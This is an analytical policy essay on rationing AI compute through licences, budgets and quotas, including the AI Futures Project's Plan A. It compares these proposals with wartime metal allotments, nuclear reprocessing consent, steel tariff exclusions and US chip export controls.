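Suppose a developer wants 50,000 more H100s. A licensing official would ask what they were for, because serving more customers is less worrying than training a much larger model. The official would check whether the site was secure enough to keep thieves from copying the finished model's weights, and what tests had shown about the dangers of the developer's latest model. The official would also consider how many chips the developer already had, because with 50,000 more, a company that had a million could train a much more powerful model than a start-up that had none.

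A standing compute budget would replace these judgements with a number of operations that each developer could spend on training per year. At 16 bits, an H100 has a theoretical peak of about 990 trillion operations per second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that:

operations ≈ chips × seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴

A budget of 10²⁷ operations (a 1 followed by 27 zeros) would be enough to run about 80,000 H100s for a year. The developer could use it on one enormous model or on a hundred models of 10²⁵ operations each. If the danger comes from the single largest model, the single enormous model is much riskier, so the budget would need a separate limit on any one run. But a large developer runs too many experiments for officials to review each one, and a budget lets them ignore the small ones.

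Daniel Kokotajlo of the nonprofit AI Futures Project has a simpler idea. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with him, the government could require companies to use 80% of their compute for serving customers and 20% for research and development. A company with a million H100s could then use 200,000 for research, and one with five million could use a million. This would slow research at most developers but not cap it, because a company could buy more chips.

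### What existing US law allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to a power to ration chips within the United States. It lets the President put defence orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities. But to control the distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find both that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market. The chip shortage would help with the first finding. The second is harder, because an order meant to prevent dangerous training would not supply the armed forces. A chipmaker could argue in court that Congress never intended the power to be used this way.

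The Defense Production Act is easier to use for monitoring training than for limiting it. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order that required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, about the work of 32,000 H100s over 90 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a President block transactions during a declared emergency, but only if a foreign country or national has an interest in them. It might cover a foreign customer renting American chips, but probably not a Californian company buying chips from Nvidia for its own use.

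Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* recounts that the United States temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism. The government allowed the model back once the company promised extra safeguards. This resembles case-by-case licensing of deployment, and it came after Anthropic had trained the model. A standing budget for every developer would almost certainly need a new law.

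### From a list of options to production quotas

Much of the later work builds on the options that Sastry and colleagues set out in 2024. Governments could allocate compute to favour beneficial projects, to spread AI development across more countries and companies, or to change the overall pace of progress. They could also pool compute in a joint project. The paper's 19 authors did not endorse particular policies and disagreed about which, if any, were desirable.

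Sastry and colleagues suggest enforcing a standing cap on cluster size by physically limiting how chips connect to each other, so that nobody could join enough of them for the largest training runs. They also suggest a form of case-by-case licensing in which the hardware would start a risky run only if several parties approved. They acknowledge that neither method would catch a specialised model that was dangerous but needed little compute. They still recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy.

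*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system to stop any training run above a set size. It would combine limits built into chips, a registry to track the chips, and legal controls, including quotas on chip production.

Regulatory proposals often use limits of 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. The training limit is much stricter, since a cluster at the second limit would contain about 100,000 H100s and could pass 10²⁵ operations in three days. It is also low by current standards, since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about twice as many operations.

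A production quota is easy to check because so few factories make advanced chips, and officials could know the total without tracing buyers. But the quota wouldn't determine who got the chips, so one rich developer could still collect enough for a dangerous run while universities went without. It would also come too late to enforce a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations. The world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, going by Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, and together they could perform that many operations in about 20 minutes. Nobody could link them all for one run, but because so many chips already exist, Al Ramiah and colleagues need the registry and the hardware limits as well as the quota.

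### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. The plan would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, and the interview summary puts the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%.

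In the scenario, the United States and China agree around 2030 to prevent a runaway process in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Companies keep training models, but under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause when the models roughly match the best human experts, and use those models to work on safety.

Participating countries use tradable permits to limit the growth of robot and compute production to fourfold a year. The interview summary gives the limit as one doubling a year. The two figures may apply to different periods, because the plan has compute growing much more slowly after 2033. In 2032 the United States has a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots. Companies want more than the cap allows, which raises the price of permits to around $200,000 per robot.

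The government pays out most of the permit fees to American adults, starting at $45,000 each in 2032, according to Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*. These figures are consistent, since permits for 80 million robots at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, and paying $45,000 to some 270 million adults would cost about $12 trillion. Robots are harder to ration than chips, however. According to AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, there is no natural measure of a robot's performance to cap.

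Five billion H100-equivalents is more than 200 times the world's total stock at the end of 2025. A developer with even a small share could train models far larger than any that exist today, so the permits do little to limit individual models. They slow industrial growth and stop one country from outgrowing the other. The capability ceiling limits what developers may train. Plan A combines a hardware quota with something close to a licence for using the hardware.

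### The monitoring behind the plan

Neither country would trust the other, so each would need to see what the other's chips were doing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, describes three steps. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would then find existing chips, mostly by looking for huge data centres and checking manufacturers' customer records. Finally, they would move those chips to sites that the other side could audit.

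Chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell their chips. Data centres that train models would have to publish basic information, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually either country could halt the chips remotely. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring equipment could be ready in one to two years. The interview summary puts the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre, which is small compared with the price of the chips inside.

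Some critics called this a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten replies that the United States already regulates addictive medicines in much the same way, with registered factories, inspected pharmacies and a database of sales. The January 2026 rule on chip exports also makes sellers ask about their customers' customers. The comparison with medicines is fair for ordinary people, who don't own H100s, but it is less reassuring for AI companies, which would have to publish their research methods and could no longer release the weights of new models.

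### Better algorithms

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can still build more capable models by finding better methods. Suppose the operations needed for a given level of ability halve every year. After three years, a developer limited to 10²⁶ operations could train a model that would once have taken 8 × 10²⁶, and regulators would have to cut the limit to 1.25 × 10²⁵ to hold developers at the original level. Better methods also weaken a law that requires licences only for training runs above a fixed size, but an official reviewing a run above that size can at least ask what methods the developer plans to use.

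Al Ramiah and colleagues reply that experts should revise the threshold regularly, lowering it whenever a new model matches earlier performance with less compute. The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission update the Act's threshold without a vote of the full Parliament, although exceeding that threshold brings extra duties rather than a ban. But a threshold that keeps falling eventually reaches small developers. A training run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 320 H100s for 90 days, which a university might have. Astral Codex Ten concedes that once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, no deal between distrustful countries can work, and concludes that the plan must achieve its aims within a few decades.

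Limits on compute may also slow the search for better methods, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this using an AI system's "time horizon", the length of task that the system has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. The paper concludes that the time horizon's growth must be proportional to the growth of compute. If both had been doubling every six months and compute slowed to one doubling a year, the time horizon would also double only once a year.

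That would make a compute budget very effective, but the model assumes away the case that most worries Plan A's supporters, in which AI systems improve their own software without needing more chips. Compute and time horizons also both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so the historical record can't show what happens when one of them slows down. AI Futures Project allows for self-improvement and still expects a tenfold cut in research compute to make the process about six times slower, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 3.5 and 8. On that estimate, compute limits would slow AI development, but by a smaller factor than the cut in compute.

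Plan A also tries to steer research towards methods that work only at very large scale, which would be useless to anyone with a few thousand hidden chips. It requires companies to publish their research. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic objected that somebody would probably publish a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware, and wanted restrictions on publication instead. The project replied that restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but that it was open to them if there were enough political support. Sudden leaps that need little compute have been rare, as a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* points out, but one would be enough to break a limit meant to last until 2040.

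### Chips that developers already own

A licence or quota that covers only purchases doesn't restrict the chips developers already own, so the largest developers would keep their lead while newcomers faced the restrictions. A budget for training avoids this because it counts operations on both old and new chips, but officials then have to monitor how the chips are used.

They also have to distinguish training from everyday use. Plan A would open research data centres to outside scrutiny and keep those that serve customers private, with equipment that lets the private ones run finished models but not train new ones. That equipment still needs development. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction harder. A model attempts the same tasks many times and is then trained on its successes, and the attempts look much like ordinary use. A company might run the attempts in a private data centre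 and do only the final training step where inspectors could see it.

Accumulated chips create another problem for Plan A if the deal collapses. Tom Davidson points out in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the plan would multiply the world's compute by about 100 between 2030 and 2033, and by another 100 by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes runaway self-improvement about five times faster, a process that would take a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

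Under the plan, each country would put its data centres where the other could destroy them. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. Davidson doubts that a government would actually destroy the other's data centres. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race. Destroying the data centres would also achieve little unless the factories and robots that could rebuild them were destroyed too.

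Davidson leans towards doing the opposite of Plan A at first, by stopping hardware growth and letting software improve slowly. Governments could loosen such a cap later, but if they set it too high, correcting it would mean scrapping chips companies had already bought. AI Futures Project agrees that limiting compute directly would be easier to enforce. The drawback is that better software, unlike hardware, can leak to secret projects. Davidson also acknowledges that larger models with readable reasoning may be safer than small ones whose reasoning people can't follow.

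### Secret projects

Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. AI Futures Project expects that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute. Its central estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of discovery. By the plan's calculations, a secret project with so little compute would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence, which is one reason the plan ends in 2040.

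Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had moved about 3% of the world's compute into China by the end of 2025, about twice the 1.4% at the top of that range. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many smuggled chips probably sit in large data centres that inspectors would visit under a deal, and no government was auditing the factories in 2025. Still, the comparison suggests that 1.4% is not a very cautious upper limit. A secret project with twice as many chips would need less time, and the plan's margin is only a few years.

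Licensing deals with secret projects less well than a worldwide count of chips does, because a project that intends to break the rules won't apply for a license. Licensing can help only at the point of sale, before the chips disappear.

### Who gets how much?

Plan A would change the balance between countries dramatically, on the figures that Forethought gives:

| | Share of compute before the deal | Share in 2040 |
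|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
| Other countries | 12% | 45% |

The United States' lead over China in compute would shrink from ten times as much to less than twice as much. Its own compute would still grow thousands of times over, because the total would grow about 10,000-fold. Whether an American president would accept that depends on whether relative or absolute amounts matter more, and for military power relative amounts usually do. Davidson worries that if the deal failed, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is now.

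Supporters reply that China has a reason to sign because it is behind, and that the United States has one because it can't safely control the AI it is racing to build. Other countries would receive data centres and access to AI in return for following the rules. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that this would also slow Chinese developers, because they build largely on American progress. It would avoid negotiating shares at the start, but it would give China a chance to catch up if he is wrong.

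The plan is vague about how countries would settle disputes. In the scenario, they ban a training practice when a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", agree that it is unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this only gives powerful states better information for pressuring each other. A fixed quota leaves countries less to argue about from month to month, but the plan depends more on the capability ceiling, which they would constantly have to interpret.

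### Limiting capability instead of compute

A regulator could also limit ability directly, as Plan A's ceiling would. That requires a way to measure it. One candidate is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually come next, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one in two, the perplexity falls to 2.

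Better algorithms don't undermine a limit on perplexity, because it depends on what the model can do, however little compute the developer used. It also applies equally to old, new and rented chips. But a regulator can count chips before training starts, while it can measure perplexity only once a model at least partly exists, and by then someone could steal the weights. The regulator also needs access to the model and some assurance that the developer has submitted its best one.

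Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes models capable. A limit based on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company close to the limit could keep improving its models this way without exceeding it, much as a company with a fixed compute budget would put more effort into algorithms.

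A broader set of tests would be harder to game, but no set can cover dangers nobody has thought of. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore keep compute as the trigger for a pause and use capability tests only to decide when to lower the compute threshold. That seems better for now because officials can count operations much more reliably than they can measure intelligence.

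## What happened in older systems that used both approvals and allotments?

The United States has combined individual approvals with fixed allotments to share out metal during the Second World War, to control plutonium made from American nuclear fuel, and to restrict steel and aluminium imports starting in 2018. None of these products improved as fast as AI chips do, so only part of each record applies to chips.

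### Metals for war production, 1940 to 1945

In June 1940 Congress let the President put Army and Navy orders ahead of private ones. Officials did this by rating each contract, at first with a letter from A to C and a number from 1 to 10. A manufacturer had to fill an A-1 order before an A-2 order.

The ratings soon stopped showing which contracts should come first. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) explains that an official who gave every contract an A-1 could not be blamed if one of them finished late. Prime contractors, which dealt directly with the government, could also rate their orders to subcontractors, and they tended to choose A-1 too. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added AA and AAA ratings above them.

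A rating set an order's place in line but did not limit how much anyone could order. Suppose a mill could make 100 tons of steel a month and had A-1 orders for 150. Since the orders all had the same rating, the mill could not use ratings to choose which 50 tons to leave out. According to *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history published in 1946, a manufacturer with too many top-rated orders for parts had to fill them in the order they arrived. The Navy might therefore get electrical equipment for ships that were a year from launch while the Army waited for something urgent.

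Even the atomic bomb project had to raise its priority rating repeatedly. The Manhattan District, the Army organisation that ran the project, began with an AA-3 rating in July 1942 and rose to AA-2X in March 1943 and AA-1 in July 1944 (Manhattan District, 1947). President Roosevelt had ordered that the project come before all other war programmes, but officials kept its general rating level with other war construction to avoid attracting attention. When that rating wasn't enough, the District could give a single order an AAA rating. It also obtained hundreds of special directives about what particular factories should make or deliver.

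The armed services wanted more than the country could produce, and no ranking could have solved that problem. In January 1942 the War Production Board (WPB), the civilian agency in charge of war industry, added up their programmes for the year and got about $60 billion, but it thought the economy could manage at most $40 billion. Industry beat that estimate by 10%, which was still far short of $60 billion. Some shipyards were holding steel they could not use for 18 months while other yards needed it for anti-submarine ships. That summer and autumn, dozens of production lines stopped briefly because they had run out of materials.

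### From ratings to rations

The WPB first tried the Production Requirements Plan, which it made compulsory for about 10,000 of the larger war contractors from October 1942. Each company reported its contracts, stocks and the materials it needed. The WPB added up the reports and decided how much each plant could buy. This was close to licensing every large factory in the country individually, four times a year. The reports usefully exposed large excess stocks, but some big industrialists and the Army called the plan unworkable. Landon-Lane and Rockoff cite an earlier study that blamed the plan's failure partly on opposition within the WPB and partly on too few staff with too little time to prepare.

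In November 1942 the WPB announced a replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan. It covered only steel, copper and aluminium, and worked as follows:

1. Each "claimant agency", such as the Army, the Navy or the Maritime Commission, estimated how much of each metal its programmes would need.
2. The WPB compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment for the quarter. An agency that received less than it had asked for had to cut its programmes.
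3. The agency divided its allotment among its prime contractors. They kept what they needed to buy directly and passed the rest on to their suppliers.
4. An allotment number accompanied each order until it reached a mill. The number worked like a ration ticket, and the mill reported what it shipped to the WPB.

Cheating was a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The number of claimant agencies grew from seven when the WPB announced the plan to fourteen by the summer of 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). The WPB still had to deal directly with companies that made general-purpose goods for many customers, because no single agency could represent them.

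The plan covered three metals, but it was more complicated than that sounds. Gropman recounts in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* that officials separately allotted 13 categories of carbon steel, 10 of alloy steel and 21 of aluminium. Contractors also had to send detailed lists of the metal in each product up the chain before any allotments could be passed down.

The government allotted metals in bulk but still approved orders for the scarcest parts one by one, because many programmes were shorter of finished parts than of metal. More steel did not help a shipyard that needed valves. From February 1943, anyone who wanted to order one of the scarcest parts had to get the WPB's approval first, and the WPB could choose which factory would make it. *Full Tide of War* reports that the government later scheduled critical parts in more detail for a limited number of military programmes,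 including ships and tanks, but simplified this in February 1944 because the paperwork had become unworkable.

### Did the allotments work?

Landon-Lane and Rockoff give figures for the last quarter of 1943:

| Metal | Agencies requested | Estimated supply | WPB allotted to agencies | Agencies passed on to contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
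| Copper (million pounds) | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

The agencies asked for 27% more carbon steel than there was, partly because they expected the WPB to cut their requests. The WPB then allotted about 9% more than the supply, apparently to keep the mills under pressure. But the agencies did not pass on all the steel they were allotted, and they passed on less copper and aluminium than the country had. Landon-Lane and Rockoff take this as a sign that the metals were no longer very scarce, since nobody would let a valuable allotment go unused. Some agencies may have been holding a reserve, but that would not explain why steel, copper and aluminium production all peaked between June 1943 and March 1944 and then fell as orders shrank.

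The plan also depended on honest requests. An office in Dayton, Ohio, that handled aluminium for aircraft overstated its needs, and at first it did not cut its production plans when it received less. It took two quarters to bring its stated needs into line with production.

Statistical tests by Landon-Lane and Rockoff found no general acceleration in munitions output when the plan began, although many historians have credited it with rescuing the war effort. Growth in most types of munitions sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or 1944. The journalist Eliot Janeway wrote that the plan "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower", and munitions output did rise by 78% between 1942 and 1943. But the plan did not become compulsory until July 1943, when Landon-Lane and Rockoff's monthly figures show output already at 86% of its wartime peak. In merchant shipyards,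 output per hour of labour rose by about 12% between July 1943 and its first peak, which they treat as the most the plan could have added. Other research attributes most of that gain to practice and long production runs.

They credit high profits and wages instead, and compare the mobilisation to a gold rush. Their evidence on timing is strong enough to rule out Janeway's version. Their evidence is weaker on whether the plan helped factories make the right mix of weapons, because an index of total output can rise while ships sit unfinished for lack of engines. Getting the mix wrong was one of the main complaints in 1942.

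Cutting the total may have mattered more than the method of dividing it. Under pressure from the WPB, the services reduced the Army's supply programme for 1942 from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, roughly what industry produced. *Full Tide of War*, which is generally enthusiastic about the wartime controls, says all the other controls would have been futile without these cuts. A chip regulator may therefore do better to set a sensible total and divide it crudely than to carefully divide a total it can't enforce.

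### From metals to chips

The most useful idea for chips is to count them at the factory. A few mills supplied tens of thousands of contractors, so the War Production Board could see how much metal left the mills without visiting every buyer. Nvidia and TSMC could likewise refuse any order without an allotment number and report what they shipped. This would catch sellers who exceeded a quota but not buyers who resold the chips.

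Rationing metals also gave the WPB a stable unit. Aircraft designs changed throughout the war, but a pound of aluminium in 1945 was the same as a pound in 1943. A regulator could similarly ration silicon wafers or high-bandwidth memory, but each generation of chips gets more computing power out of a wafer, so a fixed wafer quota would become looser over time.

The claimant agencies resemble countries with national quotas. If the United States gave Malaysia an allotment and let its government divide it, local officials could use their knowledge of Malaysian companies. But the Army and Navy shared the WPB's goal of winning the war, and American inspectors could enter their contractors' factories. A foreign government might care more about attracting data centres than about keeping chips away from China.

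Quotas also need a way to handle projects whose needs cannot be predicted. The Manhattan District often misjudged how much metal it would need because nobody had built plants like its own before, and it relied on special ratings and directives throughout the war. A developer planning a new kind of data centre could have the same problem, and officials would have to judge its request individually.

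### Consent to reprocess nuclear fuel

Spent fuel from a nuclear reactor contains plutonium. Reprocessing chemically separates the plutonium, which can then fuel other reactors or be used in a bomb. Countries that buy American nuclear fuel therefore promise not to reprocess it, or send it to another country, without American consent.

American law separates the general terms of nuclear trade from individual approvals. An agreement with another country sets the terms, often for decades. A "subsequent arrangement" permits a particular activity, such as shipping a batch of spent fuel for reprocessing. Before approving reprocessing in a country without nuclear weapons, the Energy and State departments must find that it won't significantly increase the risk of weapons spreading. They must give most weight to "timely warning", meaning whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before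 the country could turn the plutonium into a bomb. Two congressional committees get a report and at least 15 days to react, and the public is notified.

Japan used to need U.S. approval for each request to send fuel for reprocessing. In 1984 and 1985, the United States gave Sweden, Norway and Finland advance consent for 30 years to send fuel to Britain and France for reprocessing. The three countries still had to ask before bringing the plutonium home. Several members of Congress sued over these agreements, but the court dismissed the case because it said judges should not decide the matter.

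A new agreement with Japan went much further. In January 1987 negotiators announced that "blanket consent" would replace individual permissions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. and Japan Reach Agreement to Update Nuclear Reprocessing Pact* (1987). For 30 years, Japan could reprocess American-origin fuel at approved plants at home and store the plutonium. It could also send fuel to Britain and France and bring the plutonium back. The consent also covered Japanese plants not yet built.

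### The argument in Congress

President Reagan told Congress that the agreement would strengthen cooperation with Japan and help limit the spread of nuclear weapons (Reagan Library, 1987). Japan was a close ally that had spent heavily on nuclear power, and it wanted assurance that a future American administration would not strand its plants. The Energy and State departments argued that the consent applied only while Japan met the conditions in American law. They also thought a secret Japanese weapons programme would be visible in advance, because Japan would have to reassign key scientists and buy unusual equipment abroad.

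Critics accepted that the agreement would make trade more predictable, but only for Japan. In its *Testimony*, the Wisconsin Project, which opposed the agreement, put American control at more than 80% and expected it to stay above 75% until the 21st century. Japan could not use plutonium on a large scale before then without American permission, so the United States was giving up leverage. *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* (2022), a Brookings legal analysis, concludes that Congress meant consent rights to be "secured, not given away for the long-term". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission objected mainly to the plants that did not exist yet. Its chairman, Lando Zech, pointed out in a statement to Congress that nobody had fully developed the safeguards for them.

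GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, agreed with the critics. In *B-230201, Feb 29, 1988* (1988), GAO advised that the law did not forbid advance consent as such, but that this agreement failed the law's tests. Nobody could say with confidence that Japan's technical abilities, the quality of safeguards and relations between the two countries would still ensure timely warning 30 years later. The United States could suspend its consent only in "the most extreme circumstance", at the highest level of government and for as short a time as possible, and Congress would have no further say.

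Fifteen senators and 23 representatives, a majority of each chamber's foreign affairs committee, asked Reagan to renegotiate the agreement or resubmit it with a waiver of the legal requirements. With a waiver, it would have needed a resolution in favour from Congress, whereas an agreement that meets the requirements takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it. Reagan maintained that the agreement met every requirement, so its opponents needed to pass a resolution to stop it, and they did not. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that Japan's parliament ratified it in May 1988.

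Japan planned to fly 25 tons of plutonium from Europe over 20 years, but its first large shipment under the agreement went by sea. In January 1993 a Japanese ship with an armed escort arrived from France carrying 1.7 tons, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1993).

Japan has not built a nuclear weapon. That is only weak evidence in favour of the agreement, because Japan had strong reasons of its own not to build one. It doesn't show that the same terms would have been safe for a less friendly country.

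### Would advance consent suit AI chips?

The closest equivalent for chips is validated end user status. Universal status under the AI Diffusion Rule would also have covered data centres that did not exist yet, but only within quantity limits.

GAO's objection to predicting 30 years ahead applies to chips over much shorter periods. Plutonium is as dangerous at the end of an agreement as at the start, but three years can change both what a chip can do and what developers can do with it. This rapid change also gives the supplier leverage that it lacks with plutonium, which a country can keep for decades after separating it. A cloud company that loses access to new chips will fall behind its competitors within a few years, so the threat of suspending its approval is more effective.

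Inspection is also much easier for nuclear material. Japan had few plants, and inspectors could measure the plutonium entering and leaving each one. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre too, but the count doesn't show whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a dangerous model.

The timely warning standard is the part most worth borrowing, because it compares how fast officials can find and respond to a diversion with how fast somebody can do harm. For chips, the comparison is discouraging. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 32,000 H100s about 90 days. The 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites were equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, which could do the same work in:

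32,000 × 90 ÷ 111,000 ≈ 26 days

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and blacklisted it in November 2026. Nobody has shown that the missing chips were in one place or were used to train anything, and a large model is not a bomb. Still, a chip licence would rarely pass a timely warning test unless officials could detect missing chips within weeks.

GAO also suggested a compromise that could work well for chips. The two countries could write the conditions for approval into the long-term agreement, and the United States could then approve individual requests quickly if they met those conditions. A buyer would know what it had to do, and officials could still refuse if something had changed.

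### Steel and aluminium after 2018

In March 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25% on most imported steel and 10% on aluminium, citing national security. South Korea, Brazil and Argentina accepted fixed steel quotas in place of the tariff. South Korea's quota allowed it to ship 70% of its 2015 to 2017 average.

Companies could ask for an exclusion from the tariff, product by product, if American producers couldn't supply what they needed. From August 2018 they could also ask to import more than a country's quota allowed. BIS ran the process. According to GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2020), officials checked that a request was complete, took public comments, evaluated the material and issued a decision. American steelmakers could object, and often had a commercial reason to.

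Requests overwhelmed the Commerce Department. It had expected about 4,500 but received 49,301 by the end of October 2018, and had decided only 16,567 of them, according to Steel Market Update (2018). That was an average of about 2,200 decisions a month over the seven and a half months since March. At that rate, the remaining 32,700 would have taken another 15 months, even with no new requests.

Officials were supposed to decide each request within 60 to 149 days, depending on whether an American producer objected. They missed their deadlines for 79% of steel requests and 72% of aluminium requests, according to *US Companies Faced Delays, Hurdles in Seeking Tariff Relief* in the trade magazine IMPO. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that 841 requests took more than a year. GAO found that a backlog of 28,000 requests remained in November 2019.

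Paperwork caused some of the trouble. Officials turned down 19,000 requests without considering them because the information was wrong or incomplete, and GAO criticised the department for not finding out why. About two-thirds of the requests for relief eventually succeeded, so for those companies the review mainly delayed approval.

BIS improved with practice, introducing a new website and a shorter review for some requests. A GAO follow-up, also called *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs*, found fewer rejections, faster decisions and a smaller backlog, although some requests still took too long. But the rules kept changing. Langevin (2021), a policy brief for the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, counts four distinct periods by the end of 2020 and calls the process too convoluted to undo the harm from the tariffs.

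In December 2020 BIS also began to exempt products that nobody had objected to, so that any importer could bring them in without applying. It identified these products from its past decisions on individual requests. The Trump administration closed the exclusion process in February 2025 and ended the country quotas the following month.

### Consistency and unused approvals

Three senators asked GAO in November 2018 what criteria officials were using to approve and deny requests for tariff exclusions. In October 2019 the Commerce Department's inspector general found "a lack of transparency that contributes to the appearance of improper influence". Representative Jackie Walorski, who had complained to the department that it was treating small manufacturers unfairly, quoted the finding in Vote Smart's *Walorski Statement on GAO Report on Section 232 Tariff Exclusion Process*. The finding does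 not prove improper influence. Exclusion requests and objections were public, so a rival could see what a company had asked for. Applications to sell chips to China, by contrast, were secret until a congressional committee released them, and companies such as Nvidia could negotiate the conditions privately.

GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2023) found that importers had used only a small proportion of the quantities that BIS approved. Importers risked little by asking for too much, and a large approval protected them if demand rose. BIS concluded that unneeded requests were clogging the process. From December 2020, it required companies to certify that they expected to use the full amount, but GAO found that BIS had not checked whether the requirement worked.

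Unused approvals matter more under a quota. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS planned to count licences, not deliveries, against each country's allocation. If a country's buyers had received licences for 50,000 H100s but imported only 20,000, the quota could have been full for the next buyer even though 30,000 chips' worth of it was unused. The rule's purchase-order requirement and one-year licences would have reduced the problem. Counting deliveries would reduce it further, although officials would still have to reserve room for orders on their way.

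### Why chip licensing has not had the same backlog

Chip licensing has involved far fewer applications than the steel exclusions did. Just 21 applications covered all the chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026. A worldwide licence requirement that included small orders could bring in many more. Within eight months, applications for steel exclusions had reached eleven times the forecast, so BIS has good reason to have spare staff, or an exemption for small purchases, in place before it extends chip licensing to more countries.

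Exempting whole products works better for steel than for chips. If no American mill makes a grade of steel this year, probably none will next year, so an exemption can last. A chip that seems harmless on its own can matter in a cluster of 100,000, and officials would have to revisit the list of exempt chips as models and software changed.

The steel quotas were also easier to enforce than a chip quota would be, because customs officers could count the steel as it entered the country. The quotas were meant to protect American producers from imports, so officials had little reason to care what happened to the steel afterwards. With chips, the harm comes from how they are used after delivery, perhaps years later and in a different country.

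## Why have AI chip controls kept changing form?

The United States has required licences to sell its most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. It has repeatedly changed which other countries the requirement covers, how officials judge applications, and how much it tries to decide in advance. The table lists the main steps. Most dates from 2025 onwards come from a law firm's chronology, Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

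| Date | Step | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips going to China | Individual approval |
| October 2023 | Licences for about 40 countries, with an exception for certain chips if the exporter notifies BIS | Individual approval, with a lighter route |
| 2024 | Data centres can become validated end users | Advance vetting |
| December 2024 | BIS adds controls on high-bandwidth memory | Individual approval |
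| 15 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Hybrid built around quotas |
| 16 January 2025 | Lists of approved chip designers and packaging companies | Advance vetting |
| April 2025 | New restrictions on some companies' AI chips | Individual approval |
| May 2025 | BIS stops enforcing the Diffusion Rule | Back to individual approval |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200-class sales to China, under a 50% ceiling | Hybrid |
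| March 2026 | Draft linking scrutiny to the size of a purchase, soon withdrawn | Hybrid, never adopted |
| July 2026 | Better terms for the United Arab Emirates, including an exception for approved companies | Advance vetting |
| November 2026 | Licences for large-scale remote access and for five more countries; quotas repealed | Individual approval, partly triggered by a quantity |

The older licence requirements applied throughout, so BIS did not need a replacement for the quotas ready in May 2025. This probably made them easier to abandon.

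### What caused the changes?

The best-documented cause is that buyers and sellers found ways around each rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that fears of evasion lay behind several of its 2022 controls. Nvidia responded to new restrictions by designing weaker chips, such as the H20, that stayed just under the limits, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump administration's next wave of China AI chip export rules*. The Commerce Department said it wrote the November 2026 rule to stop companies from getting around its controls through data centres in other countries, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Selling a weaker chip was legal, and renting a strong one often was too. Much of this circumvention therefore complied with the rules as written, and better enforcement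 could not have stopped it.

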